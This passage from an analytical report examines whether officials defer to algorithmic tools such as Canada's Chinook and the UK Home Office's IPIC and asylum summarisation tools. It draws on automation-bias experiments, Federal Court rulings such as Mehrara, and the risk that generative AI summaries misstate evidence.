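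The experiment compared one score with another, so it can't show whether having a score at all changed how officers read. A score is also not much like the warning on Quispe's file. A 7 out of 10 gives an overall impression, whereas "check employment" directs the officer to where a fault might be and seems more likely to affect what the officer finds.

### Child protection: influence without obedience

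Of the three experiments, the one in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) is the closest to ordinary casework. The trial had a sample of 4,681 and took place in a US county where teams of about five child-protection workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. Consulting the score was optional, but teams did so in at least 73% of decisions.

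Grimon and Mills measured the tool's effect with hospital records, which are a better test than whether the workers agreed with the score. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. The workers moved investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm. They investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Simulations suggested that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

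The trial's results on bias were also somewhat reassuring. Workers with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at rates closer to those for other low-scoring children. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income appeared to halve, but the estimates were not statistically significant, and only 4% of children in the sample were Black.

The score seems to have worked by changing what the teams talked about. They spent less effort digging out a family's history and more considering what the new allegation meant in light of it. Grimon and Mills could trace this because one team member typed notes into a shared document while the others talked. A visa officer who works alone has no colleague taking notes. Working in a team may also have contributed, since the tool improved equity more in larger teams. It would therefore be optimistic to expect the same result from one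 officer with a queue of files.

### What earlier studies had found

Earlier child welfare research had already given grounds for optimism. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues reported on hotline screeners whose tool sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. According to Lee and colleagues, the screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool. Cheng and colleagues later studied screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and that the workers' judgment narrowed it to 9%. Unlike the trial by Grimon and Mills, neither study randomly assigned access to a tool.

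Other studies are less encouraging. Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate, the reverse of what De-Arteaga and colleagues found. A Kentucky reform set a default bail decision based on a risk score. Albright found that judges overrode the default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, so their independent judgment made racial disparities worse.

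Studies of other courts found smaller effects. Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores influenced sentences in Virginia, but that judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a pretrial risk assessment and found little overall effect on decisions, although Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge.

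In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias by giving people the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, they found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. They also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. They found it in the second experiment, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert, but not in the third, whose participants were civil servants. The third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so those civil servants may have been unusually wary.

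The Joint Research Centre's later experiment complicates the idea of selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues write that participants followed the generic tools more often when the tools' biases matched their own preferences. But someone who prefers male applicants will agree more often than other people with a tool that favours men, even if the tool has no effect on them, so the result does not necessarily show that participants used the tools as cover for their prejudices.

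### What makes an officer more likely to defer?

None of the three recent experiments varied workload, so they don't show how much a heavy workload increases deference. A good tool may give a busy worker more time to think, as it seems to have done for the child-protection teams, where the gains came mainly in complex cases. But in an office with a backlog, workers might spend the time saved on the next file instead.

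How far officers defer to a tool could also depend on the share of their cases that come with a recommendation. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes in its model, but does not show, that a judge becomes more responsive to a tool as she sees its recommendations in more of her cases. If this is right, a small pilot will underestimate how far officers defer once the tool is used on every file.

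When an officer sees the output probably matters too. The admissions officers and the Joint Research Centre's participants saw the tool's output alongside the case, so those experiments didn't test what happens when people form a view first. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) reported that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgment. An officer who forms a view first may therefore be harder to sway, even when the output is right and the officer is wrong.

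Telling people that a tool is flawed may not be enough. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals with a discriminatory tool were warned about it but still followed it as often as others followed a fair one. Everyone with a discriminatory tool got the warning, so the experiment can't isolate the warning's effect. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people do react when they see a tool fail. A general error rate is also hard to use, because an officer who knows that one in ten of a tool's warnings is wrong still doesn't know which one. Knowing what went into the output may help more. Grimon and Mills think their teams used the score well partly because the teams were clear about its inputs and had other information to add. IRCC's officers, by contrast, don't know the rules that sort their files.

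An employer can also make disagreeing easier or harder than agreeing. The screeners in De-Arteaga's study overrode wrong scores even though they needed approval, so requiring approval doesn't stop everyone. The finding doesn't show how many more wrong scores they would have overridden without that requirement.

### The Home Office tool that asks for reasons only when officials disagree

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration cases its staff should act on next. The tool applies "business rules" that include or exclude people under set conditions, and lists the results in order of priority. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation.

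After a year of freedom of information requests about IPIC, the campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. EIN, a British immigration law information service, carries the same claim from the Guardian and adds that officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes. But the Guardian relied on Privacy International's documents, so these reports are one piece of evidence.

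That evidence seems good because it comes from the Home Office's own instructions to its staff. How much an official has to write is less certain. Ticking a box takes a second and would hardly deter anyone, but writing a paragraph on every rejection could take up a good part of a working day.

By the Home Office's account in the freedom of information dispute, officials are firmly in the loop. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. An accepted recommendation takes effect only after a member of staff enters the action in the main casework system.

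The account is compatible with what Privacy International found, because staff can be free to reject a recommendation and still find it easier to accept it. The ICO accepted the department's description, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, which didn't require it to test how officials behave. Privacy International fears that officials under pressure from targets and backlogs will rubber-stamp recommendations. This is a reasonable inference from the design, but it isn't based on measurements of what officials do.

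The two sides also disagree about what the recommendations cover. The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC only suggests which case to work on, not whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and deportations. In August 2025 it filed a data protection complaint. Its summary, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, describes the unequal treatment of rejections and acceptances as a "design nudge". In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still called the tool opaque.

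The complaint also covers a second tool, which the Home Office uses when it reviews whether a migrant on bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International alleges that reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, and that an automatically generated "harm score" sets the minimum time before somebody can move to a device that isn't fitted to the body. If that is right, the reviewer may be out of the loop when the minimum time is set, even though they decide whether to accept the recommendation.

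Asking officials why they reject a recommendation can show where the rules go wrong, and a manager who reads their answers might notice the kind of one-sided overriding that Albright found in Kentucky. But the department asks for reasons only when officials disagree. When an official accepts a recommendation to act against someone, that person has a decision to challenge, and the file may not show why the official agreed. The file does contain an explanation if the official rejects the recommendation, though the person may never need it.

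### What a 97% agreement rate can and can't show

Departments can usually say how often officials accept a tool's output. A critic will be tempted to treat a 97% acceptance rate as evidence of rubber-stamping, and the department will be tempted to treat it as evidence that the tool is good.

The rate at which officers accept a tool's output can sometimes prove that they missed errors. If a tool gets 100 of 1,000 files wrong and officers accept its output in 970, they reject only 30 outputs. Even if every rejection catches an error, at least 70 errors get through. In general, the number of errors that get through is at least the number the tool made minus the number of outputs officers rejected.

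This calculation needs the tool's error count, which can't be worked out from the agreement rate. If the tool had made only 30 errors, officers who caught all of them would also have accepted 970 outputs. The table compares three offices with the same agreement rate. It assumes that rejecting a correct output always leads to a wrong decision.

| Office | Outputs accepted | Errors by the tool | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong decisions |
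|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful officers | 970 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker tool, officers who reject only errors | 970 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Weaker tool, officers who reject at random | 970 | 100 | 3 | 97 | 27 | 124 |

Even the error count doesn't distinguish the last two offices, though officers exercise some judgment in one and none in the other.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* gives another reason why agreement can overstate a tool's influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* distinguishes a judge's responsiveness to a tool from how often she agrees with it. Responsiveness can't exceed agreement, because a judge who ignores the tool will still reach the same answer in many cases. A simplified version of this idea shows how wide the gap can be. Say that an officer follows the tool without thinking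 in a share *J* of cases and decides the rest independently, and that the officer's independent view matches the tool's in a share *a* of cases. The agreement rate is then

*J* + (1 − *J*) × *a*

An officer who never defers to the tool (*J* = 0) will still agree with it in 97% of cases if their own view matches the tool's that often. An officer whose own view would match in only 90% of cases reaches the same figure by deferring in 70% of cases (*J* = 70%), since 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. A department that counts only acceptances could not tell the two officers apart.

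### Records that could tell the difference

A department could tell the three offices in the table apart by checking a fairly small number of files. It would first check the 30 rejections. Only about 3 would be justified in the office where officers reject at random, but all 30 would be justified in each of the other two. It would then check a random sample of 100 accepted files. It should find no errors in the office with the good tool and about seven in the office with the weaker tool and more careful officers. The ICO's notice records that the Home Office told the person who had requested information about IPIC that it checks the tool's data and rules every year using random samples. To learn about its officials as well, the Home Office would need to record which recommendations they accepted and check whether they were right to accept them.

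This kind of checking requires someone to know which outputs were wrong. A wrongly matched employer is easy to identify, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that undue influence is hard to establish when the unbiased outcome is itself unclear. Whether Quispe's ties to Peru are strong enough has no such clear answer. A department can still find out whether the tool influences its officers by using the method Lee and colleagues used for admissions, which tests whether a different output leads to a different decision and doesn't require knowing which decision was right.

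A more direct method is to have officers enter a provisional view before they see the output. The department could then count how often they change their minds, and in which direction. If an officer entered an approval for Quispe and switched to a refusal after seeing "check employment", the file would show that the warning probably changed the result. This would add a step to every file, and officers in a hurry might learn to enter "undecided".

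Logs of what officers opened, and when, take less work to keep because the software can record them automatically. They are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. If the log shows that the officer never opened the wholesaler's letter, the officer can't have weighed its contents unless somebody summarised them elsewhere. But an officer who had the letter on screen for four minutes may have read it carefully or been away from the desk.

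### From the average officer to Quispe's officer

The admissions and child-protection studies are good evidence that professionals do not always defer to machines, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment is good evidence that involving a professional does not reliably remove a machine's bias. None of these experiments can show whether the official in a particular refusal deferred to the machine or corrected any bias in its output.

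The admissions study and the Joint Research Centre's study both report averages. The admissions result could mean that every officer ignored the score, or that some followed it while others reacted against it. A department therefore can't use that study to prove that a particular officer was independent. Nor can an applicant use the Joint Research Centre's study to prove that an officer wasn't.

Better research on visa officers would still not show whether the warning changed Quispe's own result. Suppose IRCC ran a trial that hid "check employment" from a random half of the flagged files, and officers refused 40% of applicants when the warning was hidden and 50% when it was visible. If the warning never turned a refusal into an approval, it would have caused 10 of every 50 refusals in the group where it was visible, and the other 40 would have happened anyway. The trial would prove that the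 warning influences officers, but the chance that it changed Quispe's result would be only one in five, if nothing else distinguished her from the other people refused.

Even that figure measures only whether the warning changed the decision, which is slightly different from whether the officer exercised independent judgment, the question a court may have to decide. In the trial, an officer counts as uninfluenced if he or she would have refused Quispe without the warning. That would include both an officer who read her documents and doubted her ties to Peru and one who opened nothing and refuses most first-time visitors out of habit, although only the first would have exercised any judgment about her. To find out which kind of officer decided her case, a judge would need evidence from her own file, such as a log showing that the officer opened the wholesaler's letter before selecting "refuse",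 and a note explaining why eleven years in the same job were not enough.

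## What have Canadian courts done when the record left out the machine's part?

Since 2022, Chinook, IRCC's spreadsheet tool, has been an issue in at least a dozen Federal Court challenges to the department's refusals. Some applicants won, but judges set those refusals aside because of what the officer had written, not because of anything the tool had done or because IRCC had deleted what the tool showed the officer.

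### The question that *Ocran* left open

Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, describes *Ocran* as a test case that IRCC hoped would bring judicial approval for Chinook. An officer had refused a study permit, and the record contained no Chinook spreadsheet because IRCC had not kept one. IRCC filed an affidavit to address whether this made the record deficient. In February 2022, Justice Andrew Little dismissed the case on other grounds and left that question open, according to the Toronto lawyer Prehar in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*.

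In the podcast episode *Trying to Catch the Chinook with Zeynab Ziaie*, Dangzalan and Tao explain that government affidavits like this one gradually made Chinook known to the public. Andie Daponte signed the affidavit in *Ocran* and another in a case a few months earlier. Somebody then filed an access-to-information request for the drafts and final versions of Daponte's affidavits, and Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada released 103 pages (*A-2021-70080*, 2022).

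Another year passed before the court ruled on a challenge to Chinook. Prehar attributes this partly to settlements. A settlement usually gets the applicant a fresh decision, which is what most applicants want, but it leaves the legal question unresolved.

### "An Officer made the Decision"

In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Federal Court reviewed the refusal of a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, a 33-year-old Iranian who wanted to start a business in Canada installing elevators and escalators. The officer in Ankara who refused him wrote in the notes that the forecast of more than $540,000 in first-year profit was questionable without any evidence of clients, and that the plan included a budget for an office but not for a warehouse.

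Haghshenas argued that artificial intelligence had produced the decision through Chinook. He said no such decision could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Henry Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and the court's task was to review whether it was reasonable and the procedure fair. He wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

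The result seems right on these facts, because an officer who notices a missing warehouse has probably read the business plan, or at least much of it. Brown's principle is harder to defend, because procedural fairness is about process, and he named fairness as one of the two things the court must review. The fact that an officer made the decision also doesn't show that the officer thought independently.

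The judge also had little information about Chinook. Prehar notes that nobody briefed the court on how it worked and that the government didn't rebut Haghshenas's account of it in its pleadings. That may be why Brown treated Chinook, a spreadsheet, as artificial intelligence, a description that IRCC has always rejected.

Two months later, in *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Federal Court took a less absolute position, under which a tool can matter if the applicant proves what it did. Afzal Raja, who had owned a restaurant in Abadan, wanted to open another in Georgina, Ontario. His lawyer, Afshin Yazdani, who had also represented Haghshenas, argued that Chinook let officers process files so quickly that nobody had properly assessed Raja's application. Justice Shirzad Ahmed answered that Raja could have shown how Chinook specifically made the procedure unfair in his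 case, but had provided no evidence of a connection.

*Raja* also shows how hard that proof is to find. The officer wrote that the articles of incorporation did not list Raja as a director of his company, but they did. Ahmed called this a minor error, since the officer had other reasons for the refusal. An officer could make the same mistake by misreading the articles or by never opening them, and the notes would be the same either way.

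In *Jamali v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an IT professional asked the Federal Court to presume that his refusal had involved too little human input. Justice Little, who also decided *Ocran*, declined. He called the argument speculative because Jamali had offered no evidence of what Chinook does and does not do, and he cited five recent cases that had raised the same or very similar complaints.

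The government filed an affidavit explaining how the application had moved through the department, from someone who had not decided it and who relied on the entries in GCMS, IRCC's case system. Little saw nothing wrong with this, since the witness had been open about it and Jamali's side had not cross-examined. But the government's account of the process therefore rested entirely on its own file. If the file had left out something a tool did, the witness would not have known about it.

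### Stock sentences and a "truncated vision"

Applicants did better when they attacked the wording of the refusal. In the Federal Court case *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an Iranian industrial engineer wanted to study for an MBA. The officer objected that his earlier studies were in an unrelated field and that his employer's letter promised a promotion without mentioning a raise. The first objection is odd, because an engineer with a business degree would have less reason to want an MBA.

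Justice Sébastien Grammond found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). He did not object to stock wording itself, but the court had to be satisfied that the officer had considered the facts of the case. Prehar counts this as the first win for an applicant who challenged Chinook. But the applicant won because the reasons were flawed, and Grammond could have written much the same judgment about a refusal prepared without Chinook.

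Grammond decided *Khosravi* the same week. The applicant had worked in tourism and wanted to build a resort hotel on her family's land in northern Iran. The Federal Court found that the officer had answered her study plan with three sentences that often recur in similar decisions. Grammond said he did not know whether Chinook was the cause, but that if such a tool gives an officer "a truncated vision of the application", the resulting decision may well be unreasonable.

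This is the most useful remark in the early cases because it describes how a display could lead to a bad decision without an algorithm deciding anything. Grammond set the refusal aside without finding out whether that had happened. He could do so only because the reasons had visible gaps, which a truncated view may have caused.

### *Mehrara*: the refusal

The fullest ruling, from October 2024, concerned Fatemah Mehrara, a 38-year-old Iranian with a background in chemical engineering. She had run a production business until the pandemic halted it. Royal Roads University accepted her for a master's degree in global management, and she hoped the degree would help her set up a production workshop. She applied for a study permit, and her son applied for a visa to come with her.

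An officer refused them both. The officer doubted that Mehrara would return to Iran, because travelling with her child weakened her ties there, and did not understand why someone with a business to maintain would choose to study. The notes also included the line "File processed with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

Mehrara's lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. She also argued that the record was incomplete without the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the spreadsheet, all of which IRCC deletes daily.

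Tao was her expert witness, so he is a participant in this dispute as well as a commentator on it. His affidavit ran to 1,105 pages, of which 1,046 were exhibits. The government asked Justice Michael Battista to strike out all of it as argument and legal opinion. Battista admitted it because it helped the court understand the technology, but he gave no weight to the argumentative parts.

### Why the court held the record complete

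The Federal Court had previously quashed decisions because documents the applicant had submitted were missing from the record, so nobody could be sure the officer had ever received them. Battista saw Mehrara's complaint as the reverse, because the officer had seen the Chinook material and the court had not. Any defect was therefore in the court's own review, and the remedy was a motion for production under Rule 17 of the immigration court rules, which Mehrara's side had not brought because there was nothing left to produce.

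Battista insisted that the motion was still the right procedure. He wrote that if it proved fruitless, the court should deal with the missing information at the main hearing, under the principles of justification, accountability and transparency. He then treated the argument as if Mehrara had brought the motion.

That passage could help later applicants more than it helped her, since it suggests that deleting a document doesn't end the inquiry into what it contained. But Battista did not say what a court should do once the document is gone. The court might presume that the lost material favoured the applicant, or it might only express regret at the loss.

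A document's relevance depends on what the applicant alleges. Mehrara's original application alleged that the refusal was unreasonable on the evidence and that the officer had failed to give reasons. Her argument about Chinook developed as the case went on. Battista considered her case to be essentially about a mismatch between her evidence and the officer's reasons, which the court could assess from those two alone. He considered each of the three kinds of missing material in turn.

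| Material | Why the court did not require it | What this leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Working notes | They are passing thoughts, which the final notes replace, and the officer does not write them to justify the decision | Whether an early note gave a different reason from the final one |
| Risk indicators | The file showed "N/A", and the officer testified that she did not know what they were | What IRCC must produce when a file does have an indicator |
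| Spreadsheet | Apart from the working notes, it only arranges information that is also in GCMS | Which facts the officer saw in the row and which took an extra click |

The "N/A" gave Battista good grounds for his finding on risk indicators. The officer's testimony adds less. If she did not know what the indicators were, she can't have knowingly relied on one, but she might have seen one without recognising it. The "N/A" also would not show whether the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool had prompted somebody to verify a document before the file reached her, although nothing suggests that this happened in Mehrara's case.

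Battista's treatment of the working notes is less convincing. He reasoned that an officer's thoughts along the way are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to whether the final reasons hold up, and that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to read them all. That makes sense for a claim about the reasons. But Mehrara also claimed that the officer had made a "veiled credibility finding", meaning the officer had disbelieved her without saying so or giving her a chance to respond. Battista rejected this claim because nothing in the reasons suggested disbelief, but an officer who keeps a doubt out of the reasons might well have put it in a working note.

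A government lawyer could fairly reply that courts have always looked for veiled findings by reading the reasons closely. The lawyer could also fairly say that the notes, which Chinook's user manual describes as markers for any special action a file requires, may have contained nothing of interest, although no one can check that now.

Battista found the claim of fettering speculative. Mehrara had estimated how little time the officer could have spent on her file, but the estimate rested on untested assumptions, and the government disputed it. She also relied on the officer's failure to produce Chinook's user manuals and on the resemblance between the officer's affidavit and another officer's. Battista thought lawyers might simply have drafted both in the same words. In his view, none of this showed that the officer was unable to decide independently.

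### The presumption that officers consider everything

Canadian courts presume that an official has considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. Mehrara asked the court to drop the presumption whenever an officer uses Chinook. She argued that because Chinook organises and summarises an application, the officer is more likely not to have looked at the rest of it.

Battista kept the presumption that officers considered all the evidence, because without it they would have to list and analyse every document, including every bank statement. He added that applicants can rebut it fairly easily where the evidence is important. If the reasons deal with the evidence, the officer considered it, but if they pass over something central, the court can conclude that the officer did not. Applicants don't need the department's whole file to make that argument.

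The presumption makes large caseloads manageable, and abolishing it for every Chinook file would have put nearly all temporary residence refusals in doubt at once. But Battista's test relies on the reasons being the officer's own account of the file, and officers can select their sentences from a menu. The notes in *Haghshenas*, *Mehrara* and a later case, *Farshid*, all contain the words "Weighing the factors in this application." with the same misplaced full stop. Two of the three refusals also open with "I have reviewed the application." That may well be true in both cases, but if officers can use the same sentence in every file, it is very weak evidence that they reviewed any particular one.

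The rest of these notes is more specific, though. Judges have noticed the problem. Justice Grammond opened the Federal Court's decision in *Rezvani Gilkolaei v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025) with the sentence "Boilerplate is everywhere." He counted six stock sentences in the officer's reasons and called only one meaningful.

### Why the refusal still fell

Mehrara won under the ordinary test because the officer had not explained key parts of the refusal. The officer did not say why taking her son and leaving her husband in Iran would make her less likely to return. An earlier judge had pointed out that if travelling with a child were enough to justify refusal, officers could refuse everyone who brings a family member. Mehrara had also described her closed business, the steps she had taken towards a new one and the skills she still lacked. The officer doubted that the degree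 was a logical next step in her career without saying why this evidence fell short.

Battista set both refusals aside and sent the applications to a different officer. He found no sufficient connection between Chinook and the officer's mistake, so the record was complete for this case.

In paragraph 69, he limited that conclusion. He said the record might be incomplete in other cases involving processing technology, particularly where risk indicators are present, and that IRCC's daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". Courts increasingly recognise that officials must justify their use of public power, but he wrote that this recognition would be "hollow" if nobody had a basic grasp of how officials use that power in practice.

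Otchengco, in *Examining the Role of Chinook in Immigration Decision-Making*, reads the judgment as opening the way to future challenges. I think that is right for files that contain a risk indicator. But Battista gave only a caution and did not tell the department what to keep or for how long.

### The cases after *Mehrara*

Four days later, Justice Allyson Whyte Nowak of the Federal Court decided *Farshid v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). A computer engineer challenging an officer's refusal of a study permit argued that the notes showed Chinook had made the decision before the officer accessed the file. Justice Whyte Nowak dealt with this argument in a single paragraph. She wrote that the impact of the observation was "far from clear and invites speculation" and, following *Haghshenas*, held that it did not change the court's role. She found the reasons adequate and let the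 refusal stand, without citing *Mehrara*.

What Farshid saw may have an innocent explanation, such as the order in which two systems save their entries. He might have lost even if he was right, because section 186.1 of the immigration act lets a system make decisions. But if Chinook had made the decision first, the officer would have been adopting a finished result from a tool that, by IRCC's own account, makes no decisions. One would expect a court to want an explanation for that before considering whether the reasons were good.

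In *Espinosa Cotacachi*, also from 2024, an officer refused a woman an open work permit, and she argued that the officer had simply relied on Chinook and AI. She pointed to the speed of the decision and the similar reasons the officer gave her relatives. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the court answered that different reasons would have been more worrying, because the family had relied on the same documents. It considered the rest of her argument speculation, not "clear evidence".

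The phrase appeared again in *Pjetracaj* (2025), where nothing showed that the officer had used Chinook. The court said that using the tool does not raise an issue of reasonableness or fairness "in itself and without clear evidence". Mondaq's article suggests that a new standard of proof may be emerging, under which applicants might have to hire IT experts. It may be too early to conclude that, because "clear" could just mean "more than a guess", which judges have required since *Raja*. If it means more, applicants will have to meet a stricter standard than the ordinary civil one, on a subject the department knows far more about than they do.

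Two cases from 2026 follow the same pattern, though neither seems to have been decided on Chinook. In *Bista*, the court sent a Nepalese student's application back after the government's lawyer tried to fill obvious gaps in the officer's reasoning, according to Carolino (2026) in *Federal Court remits case*. Yazdani (2026), the lawyer who had argued *Haghshenas* and *Raja*, reports in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* that the court in *Kamyab* rejected an entrepreneur's claims of "mass refusal" and inadequate reasons.

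No judge appears to have decided the kind of case Battista had in mind, where the file contains a risk indicator and the applicant asks how the officer used it. Karas and Asadi's July 2026 survey includes no ruling later than *Mehrara*. No higher court has settled the matter either. An immigration case normally reaches the Federal Court of Appeal only if the judge certifies a question of general importance, and the judges in *Haghshenas*, *Raja*, *Mehrara* and *Farshid* certified none. Prehar expected a judge to certify a question about AI and fairness eventually.

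### Proving a link with material that IRCC has deleted

Karas (2026) observes in *AI and accountability* that applicants must show how the tool affected the decision but often can't get the information they need to do so. For Chinook, this is partly because every day IRCC deletes the working notes and the spreadsheet as the officer saw it, which would be the natural places to look for a connection between the tool and the decision.

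Tao's evidence shows the limits of what an outsider can know. Mehrara's side described him as arguably the most experienced researcher on Chinook, and he had more than a thousand pages of exhibits. Yet he had to tell the court that he did not know whether Chinook still showed officers information about historical trends. Battista took this as a reason not to be concerned about the missing spreadsheets, but it could equally have been a reason to ask the department, which does know. The hypothetical IT expert in Mondaq's article would face the same difficulty, because someone can understand a tool well without knowing what it displayed in Ankara on a particular afternoon.

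Daly doubts that applicants will get much further in court. In Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he reads *Mehrara* as entitling them to know "not much at all". On that reading, the department has to give the court details only if the reasons indicate that an officer used technology, and used it in a way that casts doubt on the decision. He knew of no Canadian case that had met this test. Chinook files often meet the first half, since the tool's name appears in the notes. The second half is harder to meet, because an officer misled by a tool is unlikely to know it, let alone record it in the reasons.

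Daly thinks this fits the general rule that courts do not pry into officials' deliberations unless they have some reason to suspect unlawfulness. He suggests that critics focus on access-to-information requests and changes to the law. Tao has used access requests successfully, and they are probably the best way to find out how a system works in general. But they can't recover a spreadsheet that IRCC has deleted, so they do little to help a person learn about her own refusal.

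Court challenges are also expensive. Warren Creates' *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025) calls their cost prohibitive and argues that it restricts many applicants' access to justice. Students who have lost a college place will seldom want to pay for a thousand-page affidavit.

### Where good reasons hide the problem

Battista's answer is that applicants don't need to prove the link. If an officer ignored important evidence, the reasons won't address it, and the court can set the refusal aside without asking why the officer ignored it. This approach worked for Mehrara, Safarian and Khosravi, none of whom had to show what Chinook had done. It also gives IRCC an incentive to make sure its officers read the file, whatever tools they use.

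It works less well when the officer missed something that seems unimportant to a judge. Farshid had a letter from his employer promising him a job as a network automation engineer if he completed his diploma. The officer's notes did not mention it. Whyte Nowak held that the officer did not have to address the letter because it had little value as evidence. The government's lawyer had pointed out in court that the promised job matched one Farshid had held years earlier.

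She may well have been right about the letter. But the notes would be the same whether the officer had read it and come to the same view or had never opened it. If the presence or absence of analysis in the reasons established what the officer had considered, as Battista wrote, the silence about Farshid's letter would count against the officer. In practice, courts excuse such silence when they think the document wouldn't have mattered. They then credit the officer with a judgment that perhaps only the government's lawyer and the judge made.

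The answer doesn't work when the reasons are good but the problem arose before the officer wrote them. Suppose Rosa Quispe's officer sees the warning "check employment" and stops trusting the wholesaler's letter. The officer then writes a careful paragraph saying that Quispe has worked there for eleven years, but she is 54, has never travelled to Canada and has a daughter in Halifax, so her job may not be enough to bring her home. These reasons take the letter into account, and a judge would probably find them reasonable. But the warning that prompted the refusal was wrong, and nobody gave Quispe the chance to say so.

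Quispe's next step depends on whether she learns of the warning. According to the evidence in *Mehrara*, officers' risk indicators appear in GCMS. If the notes that IRCC sends her include the entry, she can ask for the material behind it and cite paragraph 69. She would have a stronger case than any of the applicants so far. But she would still need to show what the officer made of the warning, and the working note that might have shown this would be gone.

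If the notes don't include the entry, or if a tool used earlier in the process led somebody to phone her employer, she has nothing to cite. In her application to the court, she could honestly allege only that the refusal was unreasonable. The judge would define the essence of her case accordingly and might well hold, as in *Mehrara*, that the court needed only the evidence and the reasons. The rule that relevance depends on the applicant's allegations is sensible when the applicant knows what happened, but here it makes the warning irrelevant because she didn't know about it and so couldn't mention it.

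Battista also limited his findings to Chinook "in its current iteration", which he found adds no outside information and does not recharacterise the evidence. A version that did either would need a new analysis. According to openparliament.ca, a witness before a parliamentary committee feared that IRCC would build Chinook's methods into algorithms that would become "impenetrable", especially in litigation. The witness also believed that the department was privately looking to automate refusals, which IRCC denies.

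### Has IRCC stopped deleting the material?

There is no public sign that IRCC has stopped deleting working notes and spreadsheets every day. Karas and Asadi repeated Battista's caution in July 2026 and reported no change, although IRCC could alter its retention settings without lawyers hearing about it. If the daily deletion continues, the notes and spreadsheet used for an applicant's file will usually be gone before she reads the refusal letter, so she can't ask IRCC to save them.

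## What changes when generative AI summarises the evidence or drafts the reasons?

Justice Battista found in *Mehrara* that Chinook adds no outside information and does not recharacterise the evidence. A large language model, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do both. It composes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so an officer who asks it to summarise a file gets sentences about the applicant that no person wrote.

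Suppose Rosa Quispe's officer had received a generated summary instead of a row in a spreadsheet. The summary could add that she works part-time, although no document mentions her hours. It could omit the wholesaler's confirmation that she has leave for the trip. It could also reframe the evidence by saying "She claims to work for a company linked to forged job letters", which makes eleven documented years of work sound doubtful and presents a shared address as a connection. With any of these errors, the officer would still be in the loop. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch, since every remaining sentence may be true.

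### The Home Office's two asylum tools

The UK Home Office uses generative AI in asylum claims, where a wrong refusal can send somebody back to persecution. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) turns the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary for the caseworker who decides the claim. Its Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) answers caseworkers' typed questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on conditions in the claimant's country.

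Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the error rates below are a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

All asylum caseworkers had APS from July 2025, but on 20 April 2026 the Home Office wrote in a parliamentary answer, *Asylum*, that it had not yet rolled out ACS. Eight days later, in another answer with the same title, Alex Norris, then the minister for asylum, told Parliament that ACS had become operational on 27 April (Norris, 2026).

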